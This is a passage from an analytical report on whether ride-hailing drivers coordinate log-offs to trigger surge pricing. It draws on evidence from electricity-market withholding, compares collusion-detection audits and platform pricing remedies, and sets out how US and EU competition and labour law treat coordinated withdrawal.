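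Other evidence comes from outside both companies. An airport can count the cars in its car park, and anyone can look up landing times, but only drivers know about shouted signals and private messages. Zalmanson's view that only Uber could detect log-offs with near certainty therefore slightly overstates the company's ability, because Uber could see from its records that drivers logged off together, but usually not why.

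### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if the conduct it looks for is rare. Suppose drivers induce 1% of surges, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of ordinary surges. Out of 10,000 surges, drivers induced 100, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. In general,

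share of alarms that are correct = (induced share × detection rate) / (induced share × detection rate + ordinary share × false alarm rate)

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the rest.

| Surges that drivers induce | False alarm rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |

The same test is therefore much more useful at an airport where drivers have described log-offs than across a whole country. Its usefulness also depends on how the platform responds to an alarm. At 15%, sending someone to check the car park would be reasonable, but closing accounts would mostly punish drivers who had done nothing wrong, possibly more than a hundred at a time.

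Combining two tests helps only if their errors differ. If a second test had the same accuracy and unrelated errors, 77% of the surges that both flagged would be induced. But a single full train would set off both a test for a sudden lack of drivers and a test for a fast rise in fares. Repeated false alarms can also share a cause. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance could easily explain one or two alarms in 30 evenings but not 25, yet a busy flight that lands at the same time every evening could cause all 25.

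These error rates are made up, and a platform would struggle to measure the real ones. To learn how many induced surges a test misses, the platform would need a set of surges it knew drivers had induced. False alarms might be easier to measure. The platform could switch off surge pricing at some locations, so that logging off there could not raise the fare, and then run the part of the test that looks for mass log-offs.

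### Power stations that stand idle

Electricity market monitors have better information. In a typical wholesale market, producers offer power for each hour, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. Every accepted producer receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. When demand is high, losing one power station can raise this price sharply, because the remaining stations are expensive to run and consumers hardly reduce their use in response.

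A producer can exploit this in two ways. In physical withholding, it keeps some of its capacity off the market and may call this an outage. In economic withholding, it offers the capacity at a price so high that it expects no buyer. A driver who logs off is withholding physically. A courier who stays online but declines every order below $7 is closer to economic withholding, which is easier to detect than physical withholding.

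*A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) shows why withholding does not require collusion. Suppose a company has 3,000 megawatts of capacity, its costs are $55 per megawatt-hour, and the competitive price is $60. If it shuts down half its capacity, it forgoes $5 of profit on each of 1,500 megawatt-hours, or $7,500 an hour. If the shutdown raises the price by $36, the company gains $54,000 an hour on the half that is still running. If the price rises by only $3, it gains $4,500 an hour, which is less than the $7,500 it forgoes.

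A power company can profit from withholding supply because it owns many generating units and can shut some down to raise the price the others earn. A driver with only one car who goes offline alone helps only other people, unless the fare rises enough for the driver to profit on return. A large shortage at a power company is therefore easy to explain without an agreement, but explaining one among independent drivers requires either an agreement or a cue that they all follow.

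### California in the summer of 2000

In the summer of 2000, wholesale electricity prices in California were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. Joskow and Kahn first estimated what competitive prices would have been, given that summer's demand, gas prices, imports and cost of pollution permits. They could do this because gas-fired stations usually set the price, and engineers know how much fuel these stations burn. For June the estimate was $65 to $75 per megawatt-hour, depending on the price assumed for permits, while the actual price averaged $120. From June to September, the monthly average price exceeded the highest estimate by $26 to $61.

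In May, the actual price was $47 and the lowest estimate was $55. The method can therefore be off by several dollars, but hardly by enough to explain the summer gap between actual and estimated prices.

Next they looked for stations that should have been running. In June there were 96 hours when the price was high enough for almost every gas-fired unit to make money and the power lines to the north were not congested. The table shows the main producers in southern California during those hours.

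| Owner | Capacity (MW) | Average output (MW) | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES/Williams | 3,967 | 2,735 | 31% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 47% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 34% |
| Duke | 717 | 675 | 6% |

In total, 3,913 MW went unused. Reserve capacity that the grid operator was paying for could account for at most 1,326 MW of this, leaving nearly 2,600 MW unexplained. In northern California, reserves could account for the whole gap, so Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion about that region.

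Duke's behaviour is the most persuasive evidence. It had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price, and it ran its stations at almost full capacity. The other companies would have gained from one, and a third to a half of their capacity was idle.

Joskow and Kahn could not tell from the data whether any given idle unit was broken, and the size of the unexplained gap depends heavily on how many were. If every unit that produced nothing in a given hour was out of order, only about 440 MW remains unexplained in June, and nothing remains in August. If a unit counts as broken only when it also produced nothing all that day and the day before, the June figure is about 1,480 MW. Joskow and Kahn thought widespread breakdowns unlikely, since 24% of capacity would have to be out of order to explain the full June gap, compared with a historical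 average of 7.5% for similar plants. They also expected few failures in June because the spring maintenance season had just ended.

Hogan and Harvey disputed the withholding claims in several papers, including *Market Power and Withholding* (2001). According to Joskow and Kahn, the critics pointed to genuine outages, uncertainty about prices when companies had to decide, and idle units that might have been unprofitable to run. The critics also offered AES as a counterexample to Duke, saying that AES had sold even more of its output in advance, yet its stations failed unusually often. Joskow and Kahn replied that AES had in effect rented its stations to Williams, which decided how much to produce and gained when prices rose.

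That answer seems right about AES, but the critics are still right more broadly that a producer that stays idle out of caution and one that stays idle to raise the price leave similar records. Joskow and Kahn's sponsor also had an interest in the answer, because Southern California Edison, the utility that commissioned their research, had to buy power at these prices.

Another criticism, made in a Cato Institute article, is that a price above the running costs of the most expensive station is not evidence of market power, because even that station's owner has to recover the cost of building it. This is a fair objection to studies that look only at prices and costs, but it does not explain why profitable stations were idle.

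For one of the companies, Reliant, a recording settled part of the question, because it showed the reason for a shutdown more clearly than output data could have. *Strategic withholding through production failures* (Fogelberg and Lazarczyk, 2014) quotes an intercepted conversation between Reliant traders in June 2000. One trader says, "We decided the prices were too low... so we shut down," and adds that they had taken about 2,000 MW off the market.

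The traders' conversation is evidence that one company withheld supply, but not that several companies agreed to do so. Even with detailed data on each firm, economists disagree about whether the producers coordinated. Puller, in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, finds that in 2000 the five large producers priced slightly above the level each would have chosen alone, but far below what a cartel would have charged. He attributes most of the price rise to costs and demand. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, published by the consultancy Brattle Group, argues that there is evidence of coordination.

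### Failures that follow the price

If producers invent breakdowns or delay repairs, failures should become more common when prices are high. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk tested this in Sweden, where producers must publicly report any outage of more than 100 MW that lasts over an hour. In 2011 and 2012, producers issued 1,327 messages about unplanned failures, of which 464 reported new failures and 863 updated earlier reports.

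High prices can cause real failures, for example if companies push their stations too hard. To avoid this problem, the researchers used only the part of the price that followed the temperature, since cold weather raises demand for heating. They assumed that cold does not itself break power stations, and could exclude messages that listed weather as the cause. A 1% higher price was associated with about 0.28% more failure messages. The figures were 0.16% for oil-fired stations and 0.13% for gas, with no significant effect for nuclear or hydroelectric stations. This fits the theory, because owners lose little by idling an oil-fired unit that is expensive to run and a great deal by idling a nuclear one that is cheap to run.

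The oil result could have a more innocent explanation. Oil-fired stations run mainly when it is cold, and a station that is not running has few chances to break down. Of the 75 oil messages, 56 came during the heating season, which covered less than half of the days. The researchers controlled for total electricity production but not for how much the oil-fired stations were running. Their estimates also don't support their suggestion that companies prolong failures more than they invent them. Prices had a larger effect on updates (0.23%) than on new reports (0.19%), but the difference is too small given the uncertainty in both figures.

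*Strategic capacity withholding through failures in the German-Austrian electricity market* sorts failures into strategic and non-strategic ones. Higher prices were associated with more unusable capacity only for the strategic failures. If the sorting is sound, this pattern is harder to explain by wear and tear.

Authorities can go further than researchers because they can ask companies about individual power stations. After electricity prices spiked in Germany in late 2024, the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined the five largest producers. The energy regulator's report (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025) states that these producers left an average of only about 170 MW of available capacity unused during the peak on 6 November and 410 MW during the peak on 12 December. Most of it was storage or expensive flexible plant, whose output companies sell mainly in the later, same-day market.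 The Bundeskartellamt also checked the reasons other stations were unavailable, such as breakdowns or contracts to hold reserves, and found no abusive withholding. The report stresses that price peaks alone do not prove abuse.

An investigation of this kind starts from a list of power stations and what each can produce. Uber has no such list for drivers. A driver who is offline at 20:00 does not have to explain why, so an investigator has no equivalent of a power station's maintenance record to check.

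### Screens, regret and strategy graphs

Competition authorities use screens to pick out markets that deserve investigation. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard screen for auctions, which first predicts each company's bids from what an outsider can observe, such as the size of a contract. If companies bid independently, the prediction errors for different companies should be unrelated. If two companies' errors rise and fall together, the companies may be coordinating, or the outsider may have overlooked something that affects both. Studies of petrol stations and rents have mostly instead compared the level of prices or margins with an estimate of what competition would produce.

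Regret tests examine whether a seller passed up profit. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret per round as

regret = (total profit from the best single price − actual total profit) / number of rounds

The regret calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, as in Collina and colleagues' theory. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6. Three customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. The first shop charges $10 in half the rounds and $7 in the other half, and the second always matches it. The second shop earns $6 in a $10 round and $1.50 in a $7 round, an average of $3.75. Had it always charged $9, it would have earned $9 in a $10 round and nothing in a $7 round, an average of $4.50, so its regret is $0.75.

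Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is how much more the shop would have earned by replacing one of its prices with another only in the rounds where it used the original price. If the shop had charged $9 in the $10 rounds and left the $7 rounds unchanged, it would have earned an average of $5.25, so its swap regret is $1.50.

High regret is suspicious because a seller that is trying to compete should notice that undercutting would be more profitable. Hartline and co-authors have proposed audits that clear a seller if its swap regret is low. An auditor needs the seller's own records and some idea of what other prices would have earned, but not the software's code. A careless seller can also have high regret, so failing the audit does not prove collusion.

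An auditor who can query the pricing software can look for punishment directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose freezing two pricing programs and recording what each would charge after every possible pair of prices. The auditor draws each pair as a point, with an arrow to the pair that would follow. If each program can choose among three prices, the graph has nine points.

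In one competitive example, every pair of prices leads directly to the pair where both sellers charge the low price. In a collusive example, the programs settle on the high price, but almost every other pair leads to the low price before returning to the high one. This temporary move to the low price is the punishment, and simple measures can detect it.

| Measure | Competitive example | Collusive example |
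|---|---|---|
| Points whose path runs through the busiest intermediate point | 1 | 8 |
| Arrows into the final point | 9 | 2 |
| Average steps to the final point | 0.89 | 1.67 |

The method needs no estimate of demand or the competitive price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested it on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, each with 15 possible prices. The three measures had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with Calvano and colleagues' profit index. Each measure therefore accounts for roughly a third to just under half of the variation in profits, which makes it useful for choosing programs to examine but still quite prone to error.

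The audit is also known to miss one kind of collusion. Some programs punish a price cut by charging the low price forever. Most points in the graph then lead to the low price, so the graph looks competitive even though the programs would keep prices high as long as neither deviated. Of the 101 possible equilibria in the three-price game, the method classes 28 as competitive, and 27 of those are of this kind.

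### When each record looks normal

Xu and colleagues (July 2026) show that some coordination cannot be detected by examining one participant at a time. They consider auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If two bidders each pick an amount at random between 0 and 1, the winning bid averages 2/3. If they instead always pick the same random amount, each bidder's own bids are spread between 0 and 1 as before, but the winning bid averages only 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of the revenue.

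A test that uses only one bidder's history therefore cannot distinguish conspirators from honest bidders. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders, it will flag 5% of conspirators, however much data it has. The same arithmetic applies when companies bid to supply something and the lowest bid wins, in which case coordination would raise the average winning bid from 1/3 to 1/2.

The bidders need a shared source of randomness that changes every round, such as a secret formula applied to public data, because a signal that carries over from one round to the next leaves a pattern in each bidder's own record. Bidders might also coordinate by accident if they use the same language model. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the unexplained parts of bids from two copies of one model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with almost zero for different models. That correlation is very weak, far below the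 perfect match in the example.

Regret audits may also miss this conduct. Honest bidders in the model also make errors and so have some regret, and in the simulations the conspirators had no more regret than the honest bidders. The researchers have not proved this in general.

In simulation, comparing bidders in pairs caught the conspirators every time. Detection is harder in real markets. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders who compete to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. So many pairs of bidders moved together that, if they were all honest, a test with a 5% false alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81. Observing the bidders for longer did not lower the threshold, because the similarity was real and not a product of small samples.

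Some of these bidders were the same company under different names, which is legal. The researchers could not tell this arrangement from a conspiracy by behaviour alone. They suggest that regulators instead count the independent decision-makers in a market. By that count, 150 drivers who all follow one lookout are close to a single seller.

### Tests for sellers who control only availability

Tests of whether a seller's price is too high do not apply to Uber drivers, who do not set prices. The strategy-graph audit does not apply either, because nobody can hold a driver's strategy fixed and find out what he or she would do after every possible fare.

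Xu and colleagues' result for bids also applies well to time offline. Suppose 20 drivers wait for 10 passengers, and each driver is offline for six minutes in every hour. Under the simple surge rule from the car-park example, the fare rises only if at least 11 drivers are offline together. If they take their breaks independently, the chance that this many are offline at any moment is less than one in a million. But if they all take the same six minutes, the fare reaches its maximum once an hour. Each driver's record shows six minutes offline per hour in both cases, so a platform that reviews drivers one at a time would see nothing unusual.

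Comparing pairs of drivers is therefore more promising. The platform could predict when each driver is likely to be offline from the time of day, landings, recent trips and lock-outs, then check whether the unexplained log-offs coincide. As on Ethereum, honest drivers' log-offs would coincide quite often, because they share a car park, a toilet and a flight schedule. The platform would need to set the test's threshold using places where logging off cannot raise drivers' earnings. Even then, the test could not distinguish an agreement from a shared response to a cue the platform had left out.

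A regret test could check whether a driver would have earned more by staying online while the others were off. In the two-driver prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, each driver earns 10 when both are offline and would have earned 18 by staying online, so the test would flag a regret of 8. In the stag hunt, staying online alone would have earned only 8, so neither driver has any regret and the test would clear them even though they are withholding together. The test would therefore miss the log-offs that are easiest to sustain. The result would also depend on how the platform assigns passengers, because a driver who logs off has much more regret under random assignment than at the front of a queue that counts offline time.

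The closest equivalent to Joskow and Kahn's method would be to count the cars in the car park and subtract the drivers who are online on any app. If 150 cars are waiting and 20 drivers are online, 130 drivers are offline, but this count doesn't distinguish those who are withholding from those who are asleep or eating. Joskow and Kahn could compare the idle companies with Duke, which gained little from high prices. A similar comparison group here would be drivers who receive none of the surge, perhaps because they are on a fixed hourly rate. If these drivers stayed online while everyone around them logged off, hunger and tiredness would be poor explanations for why the others logged off.

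## Changes to pricing rules and whether withdrawal still pays

A platform that cannot tell which drivers are withholding their labour can change its rules to make withholding unprofitable. It can pay drivers to stay online, make those who log off wait before they return, cap the surge, or change how the surge affects a driver's pay. The platform needs no evidence against individual drivers to make these changes, but each one also disadvantages honest drivers to some extent.

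### Paying drivers to stay online

In the turn-taking example, drivers together earn 14.0 per unit of time when only 23 of them appear online, and 11.1 when nobody colludes. A bonus can remove the reason to hide by making total driver earnings rise with the number online.

In Tripathy's version, a driver who stays online after a trip gets a bonus on each following trip. Colluding drivers miss the bonus because they have to log off after their trips. The platform sets the bonus so that drivers earn as much with everyone online as they would by colluding. The bonus is worth its cost only if total fares at the base price, with everyone online, are at least as high as under collusion.

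The platform gains from collusion in the original example, so it has no reason to pay a bonus. Suppose instead that drivers receive 90% of the surge price and still 75% of the base price, which makes collusion costly for the platform. The table shows platform revenue after driver pay for two levels of riders' sensitivity to waiting.

| Sensitivity to waiting (s) | No collusion | Collusion | Bonus, all online |
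|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.70 | 1.86 | −0.96 |
| 0.4 | 3.06 | 1.22 | 1.81 |

At 0.2, drivers earn 16.7 in total by colluding. Riders would pay only 15.8 in total at the base price, so the platform would lose money on every trip if it matched those earnings, and it does better to tolerate the log-offs. At 0.4, collusion is less profitable for drivers, and a bonus of about 14% of normal pay is enough to stop it. Riders also gain, because they take 51 trips at the base price instead of 24 at twice that price. The platform still recovers only about a third of what it lost to collusion.

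An honest driver who logs off after a trip, whether to eat or to work for Lyft, loses the bonus on the next trip.

Bai and colleagues let the platform choose its prices as well as the bonus. They find severe harm when demand is high and few drivers are nearby, presumably because there are many riders to lose and hardly any drivers to replace those who withdraw. They compare a bonus with the most profitable pricing policy for a platform that knows drivers may collude. Total driver earnings rise with the number of available drivers under both policies, which is probably why the bonus often performs almost as well as the optimum.

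They also advise platforms to assume that all drivers are willing to collude, even when this is uncertain. In their calculations, a platform that guards against collusion loses only a limited amount if there is little of it, while one that ignores widespread collusion can lose a lot.

Whether a platform should assume that drivers will collude depends on how much the protection costs. In the second row of the table, Tripathy's simpler bonus would cost the platform 1.25 if drivers had no intention of colluding and save it 0.59 if they did, so it would be worth paying only if the chance of collusion were above about two thirds. A platform that cannot change its prices should therefore not simply assume collusion, though one that can should be able to protect itself for less.

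### Making drivers wait before they return

Tripathy also proposes a freeze period, during which a driver who has logged off cannot come back online. It works best against the kind of log-off reported at Reagan National, where drivers need to return while the fare is still high. In the car-park example, if five drivers log off and the fare rises to $20, the other five take passengers at that price while the five who logged off still cannot return. If the freeze outlasts the surge, each driver does better by staying online whatever the others do.

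Tripathy's proof concerns drivers who take turns offline over a long period. If a trip takes half an hour, each driver in the example spends about 23 minutes offline after every trip. A 40-minute freeze would keep too many drivers offline, and they would earn less than without collusion. The proof shows that some freeze period is always long enough to make collusion unprofitable.

However, it assumes that colluding drivers log off after every trip. They could instead log off after every second trip and stay away for about 45 minutes. Twenty-three drivers would still be online at any moment, and average earnings would not change. A longer freeze would therefore achieve little against a group organised enough to do this.

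Tripathy prefers the freeze to the bonus because it costs the platform nothing directly. But it disadvantages drivers who log off for ordinary reasons, such as refuelling or using the toilet, and riders, who lose a driver for 40 minutes because of a five-minute break. Tripathy acknowledges that a long freeze could disrupt drivers' regular activities and make the work less attractive, and recommends the shortest period that works.

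If a platform allowed each driver one free log-off per evening, 150 drivers in a car park could still all use theirs at once. They might also stay online and refuse requests, so the platform would need to penalise refusals too, as Uber did in the UK with a ten-minute lock-out.

### Capping the surge

A surge cap seems the most obvious remedy, since it reduces what drivers can gain by logging off. This reasoning holds in the two-driver game when riders will pay any price. With demand at 1.5, logging off is the dominant strategy if the maximum surge is more than 1.5 times the base fare. Between 0.6 and 1.5 times, the game is a stag hunt. Below 0.6, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and both drivers stay online.

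Schröder and colleagues nevertheless warn that a cap is not an effective response to log-offs and may even encourage them if demand is highly elastic, meaning that many riders give up when the fare rises. The next table shows why, using average earnings when demand is 2, which gives each driver a passenger at the base fare of 1. The elastic riders are those from the earlier game, 30% of whom give up for each increase of 1 in the fare.

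| Riders | Maximum surge | Both online | Online alone | Offline alone | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any price | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| Pay any price | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Elastic | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Elastic | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.28 |

When riders will pay any price, lowering the maximum surge cuts the gain from logging off together from 3.33 to 0.50. When demand is elastic, a maximum of 3.33 deters drivers from logging off, because the full surge would drive every rider away. Lowering the maximum to 0.5 keeps the fare at a level most riders accept, so logging off becomes the better choice whatever the other driver does.

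The backfiring result depends partly on having only two drivers, who can produce just three fares. A large group can choose how many members log off to reach the fare that suits it best, so a lower maximum can only reduce its options. But a cap may still fail to stop such a group. In the simulated airport with 160 drivers, the group earns most at a fare of about $27, which includes an $11 surge, so capping the surge at $12 would not affect its plan.

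There is little evidence from real caps. Uber's limit on the surge fee at Reagan National did not end the repeated evening surges there, but no comparable recordings from before the limit exist to show whether it reduced them.

Schröder and colleagues suggest giving riders alternatives, such as shared rides and better public transport. More public transport would make demand more elastic, which discourages log-offs when the surge can rise high. Adding a low surge cap could undo some of that benefit.

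A price cap lowers drivers' earnings in genuine shortages and makes riders wait longer. Uber says a ban on surge pricing in Las Vegas during the 2020 Covid emergency made rides much less reliable and reduced drivers' earnings until the governor created an exemption. Uber has an interest in this account, and the pandemic presumably also affected the number of drivers.

### Adding an amount instead of multiplying

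Multiplicative surge raises a driver's normal pay by a percentage, so long trips gain the most, while additive surge adds roughly the same amount to each trip. According to *Driver Surge Pricing*, Uber switched to additive surge to improve drivers' experience and make their earnings more dependable. The paper finds that the change also reduces drivers' incentive to reject some trips.

The paper proves that under multiplicative surge, drivers can gain by rejecting short trips during a surge and long trips at other times. A surge may end before a driver finishes a ten-minute trip, so the next trip may pay only the normal rate, while an hour-long trip pays the higher rate throughout. Outside a surge, a long trip may cause the driver to miss the next surge. A flat sum makes short trips more attractive, but a badly chosen sum can still give drivers a reason to reject trips of medium length.

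The model considers a single driver who cannot influence when a surge begins, so it does not cover coordinated log-offs. An example suggests the change does little to prevent them. Suppose half of all trips normally pay $10 and half pay $40. A surge of 1.6 times normal pay adds $6 to the short trips and $24 to the long ones, an average of $15. If the platform adds $15 to every trip instead, its total payments are the same, and so is the average gain from a log-off.

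The change redistributes that gain. Drivers at an airport close to the city, where most trips are short, would now get $15 from a surge instead of $6. Drivers who mostly take long trips would lose, including those who have never manipulated prices. A dollar amount also gives a group a clear target. Drivers in Los Angeles talked about waiting for "2.5x" and those at Reagan National about waiting for $13, so drivers seem to have found both systems worth exploiting.

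### How surge reaches drivers today

Company documents show that pay still responds to shortages. According to Uber's *How surge pricing works*, an offer to a driver may show surge as a multiplier, an added amount or part of an upfront fare, depending on the city. The British version mentions only the added amount and the upfront price.

Upfront fares, which Uber introduced in some American cities in 2021, show drivers what a trip will pay before they accept it. They replace fixed rates per mile and minute. Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) explains that they rise with demand and include any surge. Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists other factors, including how busy the area is and how likely the driver is to get another trip quickly. Lyft's *Earnings you can count on* says that its upfront pay depends partly on the number of ride requests and how many drivers are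 on the road.

How much of a higher fare drivers receive is less clear. Uber's *Rider price and driver fare* distinguishes the rider's payment from the driver's earnings and says that Uber's service fee varies from trip to trip. But according to the first of the surge pages, the service fee percentage does not change during a surge. The two pages may describe different cities. Where the percentage is constant, drivers get the same share of a surge fare as of any other fare.

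Uber also says that its service fee has averaged around 20% in the United States for years, and attributes most of the growing gap between fares and driver pay to insurance, taxes and other outside costs. But Uber could keep a larger share of expensive fares and a smaller share of cheap ones without changing that average, so it is weak evidence of how surge fares are split.

### Pay after dynamic pricing in the UK

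In the UK trip records that Binns and colleagues analysed, drivers' average share of the fare stayed at 75% after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, but the median share fell to 71%. Drivers received less than half the fare on some trips and more than the passenger paid on others.

Drivers' hourly pay fell in real terms after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Averaged over all the time drivers were online and available, it fell from £22.20 in the year before to £19.06 in the year after. Averaged over only the time spent on trips and driving to pick up passengers, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour. Meanwhile, Uber kept 38% more per hour of driving, before its other costs, than it did from 2020 to early 2022.

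Binns and colleagues caution that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers who volunteered may also have had more problems with Uber than other drivers did.

They also found that as Uber's share of a trip rose, the fare per minute rose and the driver's pay per minute fell. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If fares and pay vary separately, the trips on which Uber keeps a large share will tend to be those with a high fare and low pay. The finding shows that the old fixed link between fares and pay has gone, but it doesn't show whether a driver earns more when the fare for a particular trip surges.

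### Does logging off still pay?

Separating fares from pay could make log-offs either more or less profitable. A driver who logs off to earn more needs pay to rise when cars are scarce, whether or not the passenger's fare rises too. Uber's *Find out about improvements to Surge*, written for drivers in Egypt, says that on some trips a driver can earn the surge amount while the passenger pays the same fare. On others, the passenger pays more without the driver earning more. It is plausible that the separation has made log-offs less profitable, but this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested.

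The two-driver game indicates roughly how weak the link between the surge and drivers' pay would have to be. Suppose demand is 1.5, riders will pay any price, and the maximum surge is 3.33 times the base fare. Drivers keep the whole base fare but only a share of the surge. Logging off remains the dominant strategy until that share falls below 45%, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only below 18%. Paying drivers less of the surge also avoids the problem with caps, because riders still face the full fare and price-sensitive ones still leave. But it cuts pay for every driver who works through a genuine shortage, and gives drivers less reason to turn up for one.

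Another partial safeguard in the Egyptian rules is that drivers keep the surge amount for their next trip only if they stay online and accept the next request. This discourages them from logging off once they have qualified, but the page lists no requirement that a driver be online before the surge begins. According to the page, surge areas also now stay on the map three times longer, which would give returning drivers more time to use a surge they had caused.

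Hiding the surge could make coordination harder. For a time in California, Uber used a multiplier that did not appear on drivers' maps, then returned to showing a dollar amount. Without a visible amount, a lookout cannot easily tell when to call everyone back, but honest drivers also lose information about where they are needed.

Upfront fares may have a similar effect, because surge is only one of many things that change the offer. Binns and colleagues tested how predictable pay was by training statistical models on over 60 details of each trip. The model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, but the one trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. Drivers' old knowledge had become useless, but the new system followed patterns they might learn.

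A surplus of drivers may be a bigger obstacle. In most months since 2023, the UK drivers spent more time waiting for work than carrying passengers, so more of them have to join a log-off for it to work. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, quotes a London driver who accepts poorly paid trips because "if I won't accept it, someone else will". The report is advocacy against dynamic pay and is based on 11 workers' accounts, but a driver who thinks this way is unlikely to trust 100 others to stay offline.

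At Lyft, fares and pay remain linked over a longer period. The company caps its fee at 30% of what passengers pay, before subtracting external fees such as insurance and taxes, and pays drivers any excess at the end of the month. Once its fee reaches the cap, at least 70% of any further increase in fares must go to the driver or to external fees. Lyft also schedules some bonuses in advance, including one that adds 10% to 40% to each ride in certain areas at busy times. Drivers cannot trigger a scheduled bonus by logging off, and they earn it only by completing rides while it lasts.

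## How competition and labour law treat coordinated withdrawal

To punish a coordinated log-off, a prosecutor has to show that the drivers agreed to it, and the law must treat them as competing businesses rather than workers. A platform can change its pricing rules without meeting either condition. Courts in the United States and the EU have fairly settled rules on agreement, but whether drivers count as businesses is much less clear, especially in the United States.

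### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Competitors who agree on a price violate it even if the price is reasonable, and courts apply the same rule to agreements to cut supply in order to raise prices. Drivers therefore cannot defend a coordinated withdrawal by arguing that they are unable to set prices or that they signed nothing.

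In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that competitors do not break antitrust law merely by behaving alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that a plaintiff who alleges parallel conduct must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. Otherwise, the court dismisses the case before either side has to hand over its records.

Courts call this further evidence "plus factors". It includes messages between competitors, sudden changes in behaviour that are unlikely to be coincidence, and conduct that would cost a seller money unless rivals did the same. The last factor is of limited use against drivers. When demand is so high that a driver profits from logging off regardless of what other drivers do, logging off is not evidence of an agreement. At lower demand, a driver who logs off is probably counting on others to do the same, but that expectation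 may come from habit rather than an agreement.

The facts of *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) most closely resemble a driver's post on a forum among American cases. A cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. No direct evidence showed that the distributors had discussed it with each other. The US Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan needed the others to take part and then took part itself.

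Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which businesses knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

*Eturas* (2016) concerned travel agencies that used the same booking system, whose operator sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that courts may presume that agencies which knew of the message took part in the coordination. An agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the message to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as proof that it regularly gave bigger discounts. But sending the message did not by itself prove that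 an agency had read it.

This report began with four explanations for why drivers go offline and return at a higher fare. The table shows how these rules apply to each one if the drivers are businesses and no exemption covers them.

| Conduct | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| One driver holds out for a better fare | Lawful | Lawful |
| Many drivers do so independently | Lawful | Lawful |
| Drivers follow a practice learned from forums | Usually lawful, but riskier if they join a specific plan that they know depends on others | A recent message to a group could be enough against those who read it and joined in |
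| Drivers switch off on an agreed signal | Illegal | Illegal |

The risk in the third row depends on how closely a post resembles the cinema manager's letter, which made a specific request to named competitors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also long treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepts it.

Drivers who agree to log off together but then stay online have still joined the agreement. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that competitors can fix a price by agreement even if they don't always stick to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Glad also noted that in a criminal case the government must prove the agreement beyond reasonable doubt, which it could not do with fare records alone.

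### Contractors and the right to strike

American employees who strike together for higher pay are competitors withholding supply, but a labour exemption protects them from antitrust liability. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers* traces the exemption to employers' use of the Sherman Act against unions. Of the first 13 successful cases under the Act, 12 were against unions. Congress responded in 1914 with the Clayton Act, which declares that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce". Courts read this narrowly, so Congress widened the protection in the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932.

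Uber and Lyft treat their American drivers as independent contractors. Jacob (2023) explains in *Avenues for Gig Worker Collective Action After Jinetes* that contractors risk antitrust liability for collective action that would be exempt if employees took it.

The closest precedent to a log-off is a 1990 US Supreme Court ruling against about a hundred lawyers in Washington who defended poor people for an hourly fee. In 1983 they refused new cases until the city raised the fee, which it did within weeks. Like drivers, they could not set their own pay and could only decide whether to work. The Court ruled that they had fixed prices and that freedom of speech did not protect them.

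The Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* cites this ruling, along with two from the 1940s about fishermen and stitching contractors, as evidence that the exemption does not cover contractors. The people in the two older cases were less like drivers, because the fishermen sold fish and the stitching contractors ran workshops with their own employees. Drivers mainly sell their own time, although they also supply a car.

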